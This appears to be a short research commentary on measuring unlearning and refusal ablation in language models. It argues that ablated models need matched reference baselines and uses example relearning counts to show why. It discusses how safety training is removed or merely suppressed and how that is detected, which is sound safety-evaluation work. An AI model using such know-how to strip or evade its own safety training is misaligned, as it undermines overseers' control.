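A matched model that never learned the behaviour is the most useful thing safety researchers could borrow from unlearning research. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows why it is needed. It compared unlearned models with reference models in which a fact was present, absent or deliberately suppressed. The suppressed models passed every behavioural test of forgetting. Probes and relearning gave opposite results on the same models unlearned with NPO, because removing the trace that a linear probe could read left whatever made relearning fast.

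For an ablated model, the reference would be a version of the same model that was never trained to refuse. If the ablated model needs 10 examples to reach a chosen level of safety and the reference model needs 12, the original safety training has reduced the number of examples needed by only 17%. If the reference model needs 200, the reduction is 95%. Testing the ablated model alone can't distinguish these cases.

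Huang and colleagues had such a baseline for safety lost through fine-tuning because they also recorded the first round of training, but the experiments on ablated models don't have one. A third model with deliberately suppressed refusals would show what surviving safety training looks like on the same scale. Researchers would also need to try several learning rates, because the arrangement of the weights can greatly affect relearning speed. Even the reference model, which would have had no safety training, would have learned about refusing from the many refusals in its pretraining data.
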